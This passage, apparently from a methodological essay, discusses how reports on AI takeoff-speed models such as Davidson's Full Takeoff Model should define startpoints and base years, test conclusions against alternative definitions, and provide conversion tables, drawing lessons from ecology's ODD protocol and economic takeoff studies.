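The definition gives both the weights and their base year because *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also uses 2020 but weights tasks by their share of output instead of pay. Computing power needs a base year too. Davidson measures training requirements in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but Epoch AI's page about the model refers to "2022 FLOP". If algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years, 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms equals about 5.7e35 with 2022 algorithms. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but a reader who rebuilds the model will wonder which figure to enter.

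The condition that AI can automate everything by 2100 has a larger effect. In Davidson's main simulations, the 80th percentile for full automation is 2070 and the 90th is 2100 or later, so his takeoff figures leave out between 10% and 20% of the runs. He also finds that takeoff tends to be slower when AGI is harder to develop, so the missing runs probably have long takeoffs. If all of those takeoffs last longer than the median, his published percentiles suggest that including them would raise the median from 2.9 years to roughly four. The three-year forecast is therefore only for cases where AI can automate everything by 2100.

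The version number lets readers tell changes in the model, such as those in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, from changes in the definition.

When an author departs from the default, one sentence is enough if it gives the new measure and how it differs from the usual one:

> In this chapter, takeoff means the time it takes for growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20% a year. The median in the same simulations is 2.4 years, compared with 2.9 years for the default.

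Davidson's passage about different domains, which confused the reviewer, needed something even shorter:

"Fast" here means that one doubling takes at least four times as long as the next, regardless of how many years takeoff lasts.

The author should repeat the sentence wherever the departure occurs, including in chart captions, since people often copy a chart without the text around it.

### What happened when modellers adopted a standard

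Modellers in ecology have tried standard descriptions on a much larger scale. The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details) is a format for describing agent-based models, which simulate many individuals and their interactions. Its designers published it in 2006 because readers did not know where to find information about a model, and many descriptions were too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the model.

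An ODD description has seven parts in a fixed order. It starts with the model's purpose and the patterns used to judge it, then lists the things the model represents and the variables that describe them. Next, it explains what happens at each step and how the modellers applied a list of design concepts. The last three parts cover the starting conditions, the input data and the details of each process.

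The evidence on whether this improved clarity is mixed. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) reports that the two earlier papers on the protocol had 2,258 and 1,783 Google Scholar citations by November 2019. It also cites a bibliometric analysis which found that ODD helped connect fields that had used different names for the same kind of model. But the proportion of papers using ODD had grown significantly only in the life sciences. Most users said they at first found key terms such as "state variables" hard to understand, and some descriptions were still too sloppy or incomplete for anyone to rebuild the model.

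This evidence shows that many modellers use the protocol, but doesn't compare how well people understand a model with and without it. Grimm and colleagues include the protocol's designers, so their account of its problems is probably more reliable than their account of its benefits.

They think a major reason for incomplete descriptions is that modellers describe the model in their heads instead of the one in the computer. Their advice is to "describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". This would help with takeoff models too, because an author who described the program step by step would have to separate wake-up from the 20% startpoint. Wake-up changes the simulation, so it belongs in the description of the model's processes, while the startpoint belongs with the results.

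A full ODD description often takes five to ten pages or more, and usually goes in a supplement that reviewers may not read carefully. Grimm and colleagues therefore recommend a short summary in the article, with the full description in the supplement and pointers to the relevant code. A takeoff report could likewise put the one-paragraph definition in its summary and the complete one in an appendix.

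The text, code and charts should use the same name for the startpoint. An author might call it `start_economy_20` everywhere and use `start_research_20` for a startpoint defined by the same percentage of AI research tasks. Readers could then search the code for a chart's label and see what the program calculated. Epoch AI's website for the Full Takeoff Model has an interactive version, four sets of results, a mathematical description and a link to the code, and readers could be confused if these used different names for the same quantity.

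### Checking whether the conclusion depends on the startpoint

Even a well-chosen startpoint is partly arbitrary, so the author should repeat the analysis with a lower and a higher one. In the toy model where AI progress speeds up as automation spreads, the conclusion that takeoff will last less than five years holds for startpoints of 10%, 20% and 30% of tasks, but the conclusion that it will last at least three years fails at 30%. The author should ideally choose the alternatives before running the model, so that nobody can suspect them of picking ones that support the same conclusion.

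Aizenman and Spiegel tested their conclusions against seven other definitions of takeoff. They changed the growth rates that counted as stagnation and as takeoff, and in some versions required takeoff to last eight years instead of five. Openness to trade still had a statistically significant association with takeoff under every definition except the strictest, which left the fewest takeoffs to study. Openness to foreign capital had also been significant in their main analysis, but was not under any of the seven alternatives. If they had used only their default definition, they would have had much less reason to doubt the result for foreign capital.

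Davidson's results contain a similar case. These are the times from 20% to 100% of tasks under his two median training requirements for AGI, in FLOP:

| Tasks counted | Training requirement | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 1e36 | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Whole economy | About 1e31 | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |
| AI research | About 1e36 | 1.6 years | 4.3 years | 14.6 years |
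| AI research | About 1e31 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years | 9.1 years |

Davidson concludes that takeoff is significantly faster if AGI is easier to train. When takeoff is measured by tasks in the whole economy, its median length falls by about 40%. When it is measured by tasks in AI research, the median falls by only 14%, and the 10th percentile hardly changes. So the conclusion is strong for someone planning economic policy but much weaker for someone overseeing a laboratory, who may be most worried about the fastest takeoffs.

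Davidson's reviewer also warns against changing one parameter while leaving the others at their defaults, because its effect may depend on those defaults. The reviewer would prefer to see the parameter's average effect across many settings of the others, and the effects of changing parameters in pairs. The effect of changing the startpoint also depends on the other parameters. Raising it from 20% to 30% removes more time in a simulation where most of the acceleration comes late, so the author should compare startpoints across all the simulations, not only in the best-guess one.

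Finally, the report should include a conversion table for readers who prefer another startpoint. Using Davidson's best guesses, it might look like this:

| Share of tasks in the economy | Share of tasks in AI research | What people earn from the tasks in the economy | Effective compute to train the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (wake-up) | 20% | $3 trillion a year | About 1.6e31 FLOP |
| 20% (default startpoint) | 40% | $10 trillion a year | 1e32 FLOP |
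| 100% (endpoint) | 100% | $50 trillion a year | 1e36 FLOP |

The table's entries differ in quality. Davidson chose 1e32 and 1e36 for his best-guess scenario, but he gives the 40% only as an example, and the 1.6e31 depends on the same interpolation between 1% and 20% of tasks as the earlier estimates for wake-up. An author with access to the simulations could replace these with medians and ranges. The table omits growth in world output because the growth rate at 20% of tasks depends on how fast computing power is increasing and how much equipment shortages limit production. An author who included growth would need to give a range and state those assumptions beside it.
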